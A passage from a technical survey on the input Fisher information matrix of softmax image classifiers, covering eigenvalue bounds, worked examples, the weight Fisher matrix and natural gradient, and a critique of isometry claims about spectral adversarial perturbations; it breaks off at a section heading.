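The constant ½ cannot be improved. With two classes, B has an eigenvalue of exactly ½ when both probabilities are 0.5. With more classes, the largest eigenvalue approaches but never reaches ½ as the probability concentrates equally on two of them. Nair (2025) studied the same matrix in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* because it also gives the rates at which softmax probabilities change with the logits. Many earlier papers had used a constant of 1, and one had claimed ¼.

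The bound on λ₁ can still be very loose. An input coordinate that raises all the logits equally can make ‖J‖ very large without changing the output probabilities. Estimating ‖J‖ from the separate layers of a network loosens the bound further. For AlexNet, the layer bounds multiply to roughly 790,000, which would allow a λ₁ of about 300 billion.

The factor pₖ(1 − pₖ) also means that saturation lowers λ₁. Suppose the inputs are the logits of the cat, dog and fox example. Multiplying the logits by 10 inside the network reduces λ₁ from 0.37 to 0.009, but the same perturbations still change the answer. A small λ₁ can therefore reflect high confidence rather than resistance to attack.

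### A three-class example

Take a classifier with four inputs, the first three of which are the logits themselves. The fourth has no effect. At an input where p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the matrix B is

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Class 2 | −0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Class 3 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

G is this matrix with a fourth row and a fourth column of zeros. Its eigenvalues and eigenvectors are as follows, with the approximate change in the three probabilities for a step of length 0.1:

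| Eigenvalue | Direction in the four inputs | Change in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | (0.78, −0.60, −0.17, 0) | (+0.026, −0.020, −0.006) |
| 0.126 | (0.25, 0.55, −0.80, 0) | (+0.003, +0.007, −0.010) |
| 0 | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0) | none |
| 0 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | none |

The top eigenvector moves probability between the leading class and the other two, mostly the second. The next one mainly moves probability between the two less likely classes, and it matters less because those classes together hold only 0.3 of the probability. The two zero eigenvalues have different causes. Softmax cancels an equal rise in all three logits, and the network does not use the fourth input. There are two responsive directions, the most that the rank limit allows with K = 3.

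Since ‖J‖ = 1 here, the bound on λ₁ is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, compared with the true value of 0.334. Without the factor of 2, the bound would be 0.21, which is below the true value.

For a step of length 0.1 along the top eigenvector, the quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of 0.00167. The exact value is 0.00170 if the step lowers the leading class's probability and 0.00164 if it raises it. At length 1, the formula gives 0.167, but the exact values are 0.191 and 0.134, respectively. The longer step changes the predicted class if it lowers the leading class's probability, since the probabilities become about (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), while the reverse step makes the classifier more confident.

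An ordinary gradient would work almost as well here as the top eigenvector. The gradient of log p₁ is (0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0), which is about 7 degrees from that eigenvector. A step of the same length along the gradient achieves 99% of the maximum of ηᵀGη.

### Computing the eigenvector without the full matrix

For an ImageNet photograph, G has about 22.7 billion entries, which would take up some 91 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each. There is no need to store them, because the product of G with a vector requires only the class gradients:

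Gη = Σₖ pₖ(gₖ·η)gₖ

Power iteration uses this product to find the top eigenvector. It multiplies a random vector by G, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats until the direction stops changing. Each multiplication scales the component along vᵢ by λᵢ, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. In the three-class example, the ignored components vanish after one multiplication, and each round multiplies the ratio of the second component to the first by 0.38. Convergence is slow when the top two eigenvalues are nearly equal. The Lanczos algorithm uses the same products but combines the results of successive rounds, which also yields several leading eigenvectors at once.

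Another method replaces G with a K×K matrix. Let Q be the matrix whose columns are √pₖ gₖ, so that G = QQᵀ. The small matrix M = QᵀQ has the same nonzero eigenvalues. If Mv = λv, then

G(Qv) = QQᵀQv = Q(Mv) = λQv

so Qv is an eigenvector of G, and dividing it by √λ gives it length 1. Both Wei and colleagues and Sengupta and Anastasio use this method. For the chest X-rays it replaces a matrix of more than a trillion entries with one of four. The main cost is computing one gradient per class. After that, building M takes about dK² operations and finding its eigenvectors takes about K³.

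With a thousand classes, even the gradients are expensive. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate the sum over classes by drawing labels at random from p, using about a fifth as many draws as there are classes. They report the following computing times, in seconds:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full eigendecomposition of G | 1.49 | intractable |
| Lanczos | 0.30 | 58.63 |
| Lanczos with sampled classes | 0.15 | 7.23 |
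| Power iteration | 0.28 | 47.79 |
| Power iteration with sampled classes | 0.25 | 3.15 |

Sampling makes power iteration 15 times as fast on ImageNet, and Zhao and colleagues found that it did not weaken the attack. Sampling is less reliable for estimating λ₁. If the leading class has probability 0.999, there is an 82% chance that 200 draws will all pick that class. If they all do, and a single rival class holds the remaining probability, the estimated direction is still correct, but the estimate of λ₁ is about a thousand times too small.

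Software can also compute Gη without a separate gradient for each class. Because G = JᵀBJ, it can find Jη in one pass through the network, multiply the result by B, and apply Jᵀ in one backward pass. The number of passes then does not depend on the number of classes.

Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on random matrices with 100,000 input coordinates, so the results exclude the time needed to compute gradients. With ten classes, finding the eigenvalues of the K×K matrix directly took 0.0016 seconds, compared with 0.0136 seconds for power iteration. With 10,000 classes, the direct method took 30 seconds and power iteration took 1.35 seconds.

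They also tried random probing, which computes the quadratic form for many random unit vectors and keeps the largest value, so it can only underestimate λ₁. With 1,000 probes of the K×K matrix, the estimate was 14% too low for ten classes and 74% too low for a thousand. Probing G itself gave estimates at least 97% too low, for the same reason that random noise makes a poor attack. The problem also affects their method for models whose gradients are hidden, which probes the input with small random changes and observes the output probabilities. On CIFAR-100, that method gave an average λ₁ of 0.0032, compared with 0.73 for the method with access to gradients.

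## The Fisher matrix of the weights and how it differs

Training changes a network's weights while the data stay fixed, so most research on the information geometry of neural networks varies the weights, not the input. The weight Fisher matrix measures how far the outputs move when the weights change slightly. Papers often call both this matrix and G(x) "the Fisher information matrix", so the two are easy to confuse.

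### Two matrices from one metric

Let θ be the list of a network's n weights, and let J_θ(x) be the matrix of rates at which the logits at input x change with each weight. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives a general formula that for a softmax classifier becomes

F(θ) = average over x of J_θ(x)ᵀ B(x) J_θ(x)

Here B = diag(p) − ppᵀ, as in G(x) = JᵀBJ. The formula averages over inputs because the same weights apply to every input, whereas an attacker changes one input at a time.

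| | G(x) | F(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | One input | The weights |
| Size | d × d | n × n |
| Average over data | No | Yes |
| Largest possible rank | K−1 | N(K−1), for N inputs |
| Quadratic form | Squared output length at x | Mean squared output length over the data |

The simplest classifier has two classes and no hidden layers, and the difference between its logits is θ·x. At a single input, the Fisher matrix of the weights is p₁p₂xxᵀ and that of the input is p₁p₂θθᵀ. Sensitivity to either the weights or the input therefore depends on the size of the other.

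### The natural gradient

Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of Euclidean length. Amari (1996), in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, argued that Euclidean length is the wrong measure for weights, and that the true direction of steepest descent is the natural gradient. With a step size α, the update is

−α F⁻¹∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. To derive it, look for the small step v that lowers the loss most while vᵀFv, the mean squared output length, stays fixed. A Lagrange multiplier gives a v proportional to −F⁻¹∇L. An attacker, by contrast, fixes the perturbation's Euclidean length and maximises the output change.

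The natural gradient does not depend on how we write down the weights. Suppose we replace a single weight θ with γ = θ/10. The slope of the loss with respect to γ is ten times as steep, so an ordinary gradient step changes γ by ten times as much as it used to change θ. This moves θ 100 times as far as before. The Fisher matrix, here a single number, also becomes 100 times as large, so a natural gradient step changes γ by a tenth as much as it used to change θ, which moves θ exactly as far as before.

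For many weights, let A be the Jacobian of θ with respect to the new parameters. The gradient becomes Aᵀ∇L and the Fisher matrix becomes AᵀFA, so the natural direction is

−(AᵀFA)⁻¹Aᵀ∇L = −A⁻¹F⁻¹∇L

Multiplying by A to return to the old weights gives −F⁻¹∇L again. Martens notes that the invariance is exact only for infinitesimal steps, or when the old and new parameters are related by a linear map plus a constant. Otherwise it is approximate, and the error grows with the step size.

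The top eigenvector of G has no such invariance, since rescaling some of the pixels can change it.

In *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998), Amari proved that a network updated after each example by natural gradient eventually estimates its parameters as well as the best method that uses all the data at once. Martens later showed that, on convex quadratic losses, ordinary stochastic gradient descent converges as fast in the long run if one averages the weights over time. The natural gradient can still make faster progress from a poor starting point. Its main drawback is the size of F, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so practical methods approximate it.

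### True and empirical Fisher matrices

The true Fisher matrix averages over possible labels, each weighted by the probability the model gives it. A common shortcut, widely called the empirical Fisher matrix, uses only the label recorded in the training data. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) warn in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that, despite its name, this matrix is not a sample estimate of the true one, because its labels do not come from the model.

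In the two-class example, if the recorded label has probability p, the true Fisher matrix at that input is p(1 − p)xxᵀ and the empirical one is (1 − p)²xxᵀ. The empirical matrix is therefore 99 times too small at p = 0.99 and 99 times too large at p = 0.01, where the model is confidently wrong.

The two matrices converge at the minimum of the loss if the model can reproduce the true label probabilities and there is enough data for its capacity. Kunstner and colleagues consider both conditions unlikely in deep learning, where large networks fit their training labels almost perfectly. High accuracy does not guarantee that the matrices agree. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical matrix was badly wrong for models with at least 85% accuracy but right for one with 73%, because only that model matched the way the data arose. On a small regression problem about Boston house prices,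 using the empirical matrix instead of the true one produced steps in almost the opposite direction to the natural gradient.

Drawing one label per input from the model's own output gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher matrix with the same amount of computation as the empirical matrix. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that methods based on the empirical matrix may work in practice because they adapt to noise in the gradients, an effect that would have little to do with information geometry.

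The same shortcut would defeat the purpose of the input matrix. With a single recorded label y, G(x) would reduce to g_y g_yᵀ, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue lies along the ordinary loss gradient.

Confusingly, authors closer to statistics often write "empirical" when they average over a finite set of inputs but still draw the labels from the model. The eigenvalue studies below use the word in that sense.

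### Eigenvalues in wide random networks

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated how the eigenvalues of F depend on a network's width M, the number of units in a typical hidden layer. They assumed a fully connected network with a fixed number of layers and outputs, random weights with variance proportional to 1/M, and random Gaussian inputs. The network's outputs were plain numbers and the loss was squared error, so the identity matrix replaced B.

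As the network's width M grows, the average eigenvalue shrinks as 1/M and the largest grows as M. The number of weights grows as M², so the sum of all the eigenvalues grows as M. The few largest eigenvalues, one per output, also grow as M, so their share of the sum stays fixed. Changing the weights in a few directions therefore changes the outputs a great deal, while most other changes barely affect them.

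These large eigenvalues limit the speed of training. With a squared-error loss, ordinary gradient descent cannot converge to a minimum with zero loss if the step size is above 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of F. When Karakida and colleagues trained networks of different widths on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, training broke down at step sizes close to this prediction.

A second paper extended the theory to softmax classifiers and to changes in the inputs and hidden activities: Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*. The scaling laws are:

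| What varies | Output | Average eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Linear | Proportional to 1/M | Proportional to M |
| Weights | Softmax | Proportional to 1/M | Proportional to M |
| Inputs and hidden activities | Linear | Proportional to 1/M | Independent of M |

With softmax there are K large eigenvalues, and they are more spread out than with linear outputs. The matrix in the last row differs from G(x) because it averages over the data. It therefore measures the effect of adding the same small change to every example, whereas a fooling perturbation is usually made for one input. Karakida and colleagues speculate about a connection between this matrix's top eigenvector and fooling inputs.

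The sizes of the eigenvalues also depend on how the weights are scaled. If we write each weight as a standard random number times a fixed factor proportional to 1/√M, and treat the random numbers as the parameters, the growth with width disappears. This change doesn't affect the natural gradient, but it does affect whether F has "very large" eigenvalues.

Karakida and colleagues also followed two-class networks of width 2,000 as they trained from random weights. The largest eigenvalue of the softmax version of F fell towards zero as the predictions approached certainty, while that of the version without softmax hardly changed. As predictions saturate, the entries of B approach zero, which lowers sensitivity to the weights just as it lowers λ₁ of G.

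### Networks with dynamical isometry

In very deep networks, small changes can grow or fade as they pass through the layers. A network has dynamical isometry if every singular value of its input–output Jacobian is 1, so that small input changes keep their Euclidean length at the raw outputs. The condition applies to the network as a whole and does not involve softmax or the Fisher metric, unlike other uses of "isometry" in this field. Random orthogonal weights with a suitable activation function can achieve it approximately.

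Hayase and Karakida (2020), in *The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry*, studied the weight matrix of such networks at a single input, again with a squared-error loss. They worked with H = J_θJ_θᵀ/M, an M × M matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as the weight matrix divided by M. Adding a layer changes it as follows:

H_new = qI + W D H D Wᵀ

Here q is the mean squared activity entering the new layer, W holds the new layer's weights, and D holds the slopes of the activation function before it. The term qI comes from the new weights, and the other term comes from the weights of earlier layers. If W is orthogonal and D is close to the identity, that other term leaves the eigenvalues of H almost unchanged. Each layer then adds about q to every eigenvalue, so after ten layers nearly all M eigenvalues are close to 10q.

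The singular values of the input Jacobian, by contrast, stay at 1 at any depth. If a softmax followed such a network, G would have the same eigenvalues as B, none above ½, regardless of the number of layers. A deeper network can therefore become more sensitive to its weights without becoming more sensitive to its input.

When q is 1, the theory predicts that training fails if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the number of layers. Hayase and Karakida trained networks on 500 images from CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and accuracy fell sharply near that step size.

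The proof assumes infinite width and an output layer with as many units as the hidden layers, unlike a ten-class classifier. It also assumes asymptotic freeness, a kind of independence between large random matrices, which *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron* (2021) later established for random orthogonal weights. The spectrum is even at one input but may not stay even when the matrix is averaged over many. In numerical tests with many inputs, the largest eigenvalue of the averaged matrix did not follow the single-input pattern.

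### Whole networks as points

Another line of work describes a network by its output distributions on a fixed set of inputs rather than by its weights. This puts networks with different architectures in the same space, even though their weights can't be compared directly. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) measured the distance between two networks by averaging −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) over the inputs, where p and q are the two networks' output distributions on an input. This quantity is a function of the Fisher–Rao distance between p and q.

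They recorded the predictions of many image classifiers throughout training. Although the space of predictions has a huge number of dimensions, the training paths lay close to a single surface with only a few. Architecture visibly affected the path, while the optimiser, regularisation and initial weights had little effect. Larger networks moved along a similar surface to smaller ones, but faster.

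This finding covers whole training runs. The eigenvalues of F at random weights could not have established it, because they describe only small changes around one setting of the weights. But the finding concerns predictions on ordinary images, so two networks can be close together in this space and still respond differently to a perturbed image.

### From weights to inputs

For a fully connected network, the two geometries meet in the first layer, which computes W₁x + b₁ from its weights W₁ and biases b₁. Adding η to the input has exactly the same effect on the output as adding W₁η to the biases. If S is the block of the single-input weight matrix that belongs to b₁, then

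G(x) = W₁ᵀSW₁

The largest eigenvalue of S cannot exceed that of the whole single-input Fisher matrix of the weights. Low sensitivity to the weights at x therefore guarantees low sensitivity to the input at x, provided W₁ does not stretch any direction much.

Sokół and Park (2018), in *Information Geometry of Orthogonal Initializations and Training*, derived a bound in the other direction for wide random networks. The largest eigenvalue of F grows at most roughly as the square of the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the first hidden layer to the output. Limiting how much the later layers can magnify a change therefore limits sensitivity to the weights. But keeping the largest eigenvalue of F small does not by itself limit sensitivity to the input, because W₁ can still be any size.

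For example, in the two-class classifier without hidden layers, x = (1, 0) and θ = (2, 0) give the leading class a probability of 0.88. The largest eigenvalue is 0.105 for the Fisher matrix of the weights and 0.42 for G, and the smallest perturbation that produces a tie has length 1. Raising the second weight from 0 to 100 changes neither the output nor the Fisher matrix of the weights at x, because the second input coordinate is zero. But the largest eigenvalue of G rises to about 1,050, and a perturbation of length 0.02 is enough for a tie.

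Averaging over a training set may not reveal the problem. If the second coordinate is a border pixel that is black in every training image, the second weight has no effect on the training loss or on F, but an attacker can still exploit that weight. Even for an image in the training set, F gives only a weak guarantee, because with N images the largest eigenvalue of the single-input weight matrix can be up to N times that of F. The single-input matrix is more informative, and *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (Martin and Elster, 2019) uses it to detect fooling inputs.

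## In what sense a perturbation is an isometry

A small input change of a given Euclidean length moves the output furthest when it points along the top eigenvector of G(x). Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the optimal perturbation is an isometry between the input space and the output space. This cannot be literally true, because a perturbation is a vector and an isometry is a map. Their theorem is about the network, which preserves length along the path that starts in the perturbation's direction. This result is correct, but it holds equally for many other perturbations, including an ordinary gradient step.

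### The spectral attack

The one-step spectral attack, as Zhao and colleagues call it, moves the input by the permitted length along the top eigenvector of G, with the sign that raises the loss.

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) had already used the same eigenvector to train classifiers whose outputs change little around each training input. A later paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), explains why the method needs an eigenvector. The KL divergence between the outputs at x and x + η has its minimum at η = 0, so its gradient there is zero and the direction has to come from the second derivatives. The matrix in the 2015 paper consists of these second derivatives at η = 0, which are the entries of G(x), although Zhao and colleagues remark that their matrix differs from it.

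An eigenvector determines a direction only up to sign, and papers choose the sign in different ways. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, choose the sign that lowers the probability of the original class more. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) uses the sign that gives the larger KL divergence. That rule suits virtual adversarial training because it needs no label, but it can pick the wrong sign for a fooling input. Suppose the inputs are the logits themselves and p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Moving along the top eigenvector changes the leading class's logit in one direction and the other two in the opposite direction. A step of length 1 that raises the leading class's probability to 0.69 has a KL divergence of 0.184. The reverse step lowers that probability to 0.16 and changes the predicted class, but its KL divergence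 is only 0.158.

### The definition and the theorem

Zhao and colleagues treat the inputs and the outputs as two curved spaces. The outputs have the Fisher metric, and the inputs have G(x), the same metric pulled back through the network f. A geodesic is a path that is the shortest route between any two nearby points on it. The exponential map, Exp, turns a vector η at x into the geodesic that leaves x in the direction of η. They call η optimal if f is an isometry along that geodesic.

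They also use the Riemannian submersion, a standard notion from geometry. A submersion smoothly maps one space onto another of the same or lower dimension, and its derivative can produce every direction in the target space. Directions that the derivative sends to zero are called vertical, and those perpendicular to them are horizontal. The submersion is Riemannian if its derivative preserves the length of every horizontal vector. Projecting the points of a room onto the floor is an example, because moving straight up doesn't change the projection and a level step keeps its length. For a classifier, the ignored directions are vertical and the responsive ones are horizontal.

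Let R be the K × d Jacobian of the probabilities, not the logits. The theorem is that if f is smooth and RRᵀ is nonsingular, a sufficiently small perturbation from the spectral attack is optimal. The proof uses the largest eigenvalue of G, which is positive because RRᵀ is nonsingular. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is perpendicular to the kernel of G, so η is horizontal. A Riemannian submersion preserves the lengths of horizontal vectors, so f preserves length along the geodesic that starts in the direction η.

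### Why isometry does not single out the eigenvector

However, f preserves carried-back length in every direction by construction, because the length of η under G is defined as the length of the output change that η causes. In the earlier example with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a step of Euclidean length 0.1 along the top eigenvector has a carried-back length of 0.058 and moves the output by 0.058. For the same step along the second eigenvector, both values are 0.035. Even an ignored direction meets the condition, since both values are zero.

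The output change per unit of Euclidean length does differ, at 0.58 for the first eigenvector and 0.35 for the second. If the attacker's limit were instead a carried-back length of 0.1, it would allow a step of Euclidean length 0.173 along the first eigenvector or 0.282 along the second, and both would move the output by 0.1. No responsive direction would change the output more than any other. The top eigenvector therefore stands out only because the limit is Euclidean, and Wei and colleagues derive it from that limit alone, without mentioning isometry. *FRInGe* (2026), which uses G to work out which pixels a prediction depends on, also separately caps movement in the input space, because a large change to an image can have a small carried-back length.

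Requiring η to be horizontal excludes little. If v is an ignored direction, then vᵀGv = Σ pₖ(gₖ·v)² = 0. Softmax probabilities are never zero, so v is perpendicular to every class gradient gₖ. The gradient of the loss is −g_y, where y is the correct label, so it is horizontal too. By Zhao and colleagues' definition, a small gradient step is therefore as "optimal" as a spectral one, and the theorem cannot explain any advantage of the spectral attack over the gradient.

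The isometry also cannot explain why networks are easy to fool, although Zhao and colleagues present it as a generalisation of the linear account of fooling inputs, since it does not require a linear network. It holds just as well for a network that is hard to fool. In the two-class classifier discussed earlier, raising one weight made a tie possible with a perturbation 50 times smaller, yet the network preserves carried-back length both before and after the change, and only λ₁ reflects the difference.

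### A premise that always fails

The theorem assumes that RRᵀ is nonsingular, but for a softmax classifier it is always singular. The K probabilities sum to one, so their derivatives with respect to any input coordinate sum to zero. Each column of R therefore sums to zero, so RRᵀ maps the all-ones vector to zero.

The remedy is to drop one redundant probability. Shi-Garrier and colleagues describe a distribution by its first K−1 probabilities. The change in the last one is minus the sum of the other changes, so the Fisher formula becomes

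‖u‖² = Σ uᵢ²/pᵢ + (Σ uᵢ)²/p_K, with both sums over i = 1, …, K−1

This gives the same lengths as before, and its matrix is nonsingular. The Jacobian of the K−1 probabilities can then have full rank, as Shi-Garrier and colleagues assume it does. The assumption fails for ResNet-18, a common ImageNet classifier. It computes its 1,000 logits from 512 numbers, so its Jacobian has rank at most 512, while full rank would be 999.

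The eigenvector part of the proof holds without full rank as long as λ₁ is positive, which is true whenever some input change affects the output to first order. Lack of smoothness is a less serious problem, because the argument still holds inside each linear region of a piecewise linear network.

### Shortest paths under a degenerate metric

A harder problem is that the usual equation for geodesics contains the inverse of the metric's matrix, and G has no inverse if the metric gives any direction zero length. Such a metric is called degenerate or singular. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024) notes that it allows paths of zero length between different points. The first paper in that series, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (2022), shows that a network sends points joined by such a path to the same output.

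The three-class example has a fourth input that the network does not use. A path between two inputs can move any distance along that coordinate without getting longer, so the shortest path is not unique and η does not determine it.

Requiring the path to move only in responsive directions would remove such detours. But G alone does not determine those directions, because if v is ignored, then wᵀGv = 0 for every w, so every direction is perpendicular to v under G. Tron and colleagues therefore define the responsive directions as those perpendicular to the ignored ones in ordinary Euclidean geometry. If the Jacobian also has full rank near x, each short path in the output space corresponds to exactly one path from x that moves only in responsive directions, and the two have the same length.

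The path in the input space is generally curved, whereas the spectral attack takes a straight step. Tron and colleagues treat that step as a linear approximation to the harder problem of finding the geodesic that moves the output furthest while ending within Euclidean distance ε of x.

### What the theorem gets right

The theorem is useful because it shows that the top eigenvector has no component in the ignored directions. Any perturbation η is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one responsive and one ignored, and only the responsive part contributes to ηᵀGη. If the responsive part's Euclidean length is a fraction c of η's, then removing the ignored part and rescaling the rest to the original length multiplies the first-order output change by 1/c.

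For random noise on a CIFAR-10 image, at least 99.7% of the squared length is wasted on average. The gradient-sign step also wastes some of its squared length. In the three-class example, the gradient of log p₁ is (0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0) and its signs are (1, −1, −1, 0). One ninth of the sign vector's squared length lies along (1, 1, 1, 0), which raises all the logits equally and has no effect. This is a loss only under a Euclidean limit, because an L∞ limit allows every coordinate to move by the full amount.

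### When the eigenvector is the gradient

Zhang and colleagues show that G is the variance, under p, of the gradients of the logits. A variance can be written as a sum over pairs, which gives

G = Σ pᵢpⱼ ∇(zᵢ − zⱼ)∇(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ, over all pairs i < j

Each pair of classes adds a term to G along the gradient of the difference between their logits, weighted by the product of their probabilities. For p = (0.60, 0.39, 0.01), the weights are 0.234 for the first two classes, 0.006 for the first and third, and 0.004 for the second and third. Unless the third logit is far more sensitive to the input than the others, G is close to p₁p₂∇s∇sᵀ, where s = z₁ − z₂, so its top eigenvector points nearly along ∇s.

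If class 1 is the correct label, the gradient of the loss is −Σ pⱼ∇(z₁ − zⱼ), where the sum is over the other classes. When class 2 has nearly all of the remaining probability, this is approximately −p₂∇s. The spectral step, with its sign chosen to raise the loss, is then the same as the gradient step.

For the loss gradient to align with the top eigenvector of the Fisher metric, the second class must be far more likely than the third; high confidence in the first class is not enough. Consider an input with two coordinates, where z₁ is constant, z₂ rises at rate 1 with the first coordinate and z₃ rises at rate 1 with the second. If the class probabilities are p = (0.980, 0.011, 0.009), the gradient is (0.011, 0.009), so a step along it raises both z₂ and z₃. The top eigenvector lies almost entirely along the first coordinate, about 42 degrees from the gradient. A straight step along the eigenvector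 reaches a tie between the first two classes at a length of 4.5, compared with 5.8 along the gradient.

The top eigenvector also may not point towards the nearest tie. Suppose p = (0.988, 0.010, 0.002) and z₃ rises twice as fast as before. The nearest tie is now with the third class, 3.1 away along the second coordinate. But the top eigenvector still points towards the tie with the second class, which is 4.6 away, because it maximises the initial change in the output regardless of how far away a tie is.

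Wei and colleagues object that gradient attacks can produce "pseudo-attacks", which raise the loss but leave the predicted class unchanged, and they offer the eigenvector as a remedy. But any step that stops short of a tie between classes is a pseudo-attack in this sense, whichever method chose its direction. As a multi-step attack nears a tie between two classes, those two usually hold most of the probability, and the eigenvector and gradient directions converge.

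### Four meanings of isometry

Research on neural networks uses "isometry" for at least four properties. Two were mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues' property and dynamical isometry, which concerns the raw outputs of very deep networks. A third is the partial isometry that Shi-Garrier and colleagues set as a training goal, in which a responsive input change of Euclidean length ε moves the output by exactly δ, the Fisher–Rao margin. This requires all K−1 positive eigenvalues of G to equal δ²/ε².

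The fourth concerns distances between whole examples. In *Isometric representations in neural networks improve robustness*, Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2025) add a penalty to the loss whenever a block of layers changes the distance between two training examples of the same class.

| Meaning | Lengths that should match | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Carried-back length of an input change and Fisher length of the output change | Always, by construction |
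| Dynamical isometry | Euclidean length of an input change and of the change in raw outputs | For some choices of random weights, approximately |
| Partial isometry | Euclidean length of a responsive input change and Fisher length of the output change, up to a fixed scale | Only if training achieves it |
| Distance-preserving layers | Euclidean distance between two examples of a class, before and after the layers | Only if training achieves it |

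A network can have dynamical isometry without being a partial isometry. Without its unused fourth input, the network in the three-class example passes its three inputs on unchanged as logits, so it has exact dynamical isometry. It is not a partial isometry, because the positive eigenvalues of G are 0.334 and 0.126, so equal steps along the two eigenvectors move the output by different amounts. In an exact partial isometry, every responsive direction would be a top eigenvector, and the spectral attack's criterion would rank them all equally.

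Beshkov and colleagues argue that preserving distances makes a network robust because a map that preserves every distance cannot magnify a small change. Their penalty enforces much less than this, since it compares only training examples of the same class. On simple artificial data, they found that the trained map preserved distances everywhere except around the boundaries between classes, which fooling inputs cross. The penalty improved robustness on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but they tested it only against the gradient-sign step. The strongest setting cut ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.8% to 25.4%, although a mild setting raised it to 86.8%.

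To be robust, a layer only needs to avoid magnifying distances; it doesn't have to preserve them. *Contributions à la Robustesse de l'Apprentissage Machine* (Shi-Garrier, 2024) describes Parseval networks, which aim for this by keeping the rows of each weight matrix nearly orthogonal, so that the matrix has no singular value much above 1.

### Which metric should the inputs have?

The Euclidean length of a change to the input has an exact statistical meaning. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) model an observer whose internal response to an image is a function of the pixels plus independent random noise of equal size in every component. The Fisher matrix of the image for that observer is AᵀA, where A is the Jacobian of the function. If the function returns the pixels unchanged, AᵀA is the identity matrix and Fisher length equals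 Euclidean length. A limit on Euclidean length is therefore the right one for hiding a change from a sensor with independent noise of equal size at every pixel.

People are not equally sensitive to all distortions of the same Euclidean length. Berardino and colleagues computed the top and bottom eigenvectors of AᵀA for several models of vision, which give the distortions that each model predicts to be most and least visible. They then measured how strongly they had to add each distortion to a photograph before people could pick out the distorted version 75% of the time. If Euclidean length were the right measure, this threshold would be the same in every direction. Each model they had trained on people's ratings of distorted images predicted the threshold better than that for at least one of its two distortions.

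The best predictions came from a model with 12 parameters that imitates an early stage of the visual pathway. A generic neural network with 436,908 parameters did worse, although it had matched the human ratings slightly better on held-out images. The experiment used only six photographs and 19 observers, so it is better evidence of which models fail than of what the correct metric is.

Other simple measures have the same weakness. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several with people's judgements of when a change to an image becomes just noticeable, and none matched. The L3 length, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed sizes of the pixel changes, came closest but still left large variation.

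If a matrix H(x) did describe what people notice, the attacker's problem would be to maximise ηᵀGη while keeping ηᵀHη fixed. The same Lagrange multiplier argument as before gives

Gη = λHη

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same equation as a way to find the distortions on which two models of vision differ most. Here the two "models" are the classifier and a human observer.

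With two classes and an invertible H, the best perturbation is proportional to H⁻¹∇s. Suppose ∇s = (1, 1) and a change to the second coordinate is ten times as visible as the same change to the first, so H is diagonal with entries 1 and 100. The best perturbation is then proportional to (1, 0.01). The Euclidean solution, proportional to (1, 1), moves the output only a fifth as far for the same visibility.

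H is hard to find. An attacker who maximises the ratio of ηᵀGη to ηᵀHη will seek out directions in which H is small, including those in which it is smaller than it should be. Berardino and colleagues found that the distortions to which the deep layers of an image classifier are least sensitive tend to be more visible to people than those from earlier layers, which suggests that deep layers are a poor source for H. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, add that attacks can fool every learned measure of visual similarity.

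Visibility may not be the right criterion either. Muthukumar and colleagues altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, all with the same L∞ length, which means that the largest change to any colour value was always 240 of the 255 possible levels. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours each changed the picture obviously, but it still showed a rose hip. The fourth change turned it into a picture of something else, so a classifier that kept its original answer would be wrong.

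Muthukumar and colleagues therefore measure how far a perturbation goes towards images of other classes. For each such direction, they divide the perturbation's component along it by the distance at which the true label changes, which they estimate from training images. The size of the perturbation is the largest of these ratios. Only movement towards another class counts, so η and −η can have different sizes. No quadratic form has that property, and finding the worst perturbation under this measure is no longer an eigenvector problem.

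## How small a change the geometry says is enough

To change a classifier's answer, a perturbation must move the output at least as far as the nearest point where two classes tie for most likely. The Fisher–Rao margin δ is this distance, and the input Fisher matrix G(x) gives how fast the output starts to move as the input leaves x. Together they give an estimate of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. With an upper bound on G around x, they also give a size below which no perturbation can change it.

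### An estimate and a guarantee

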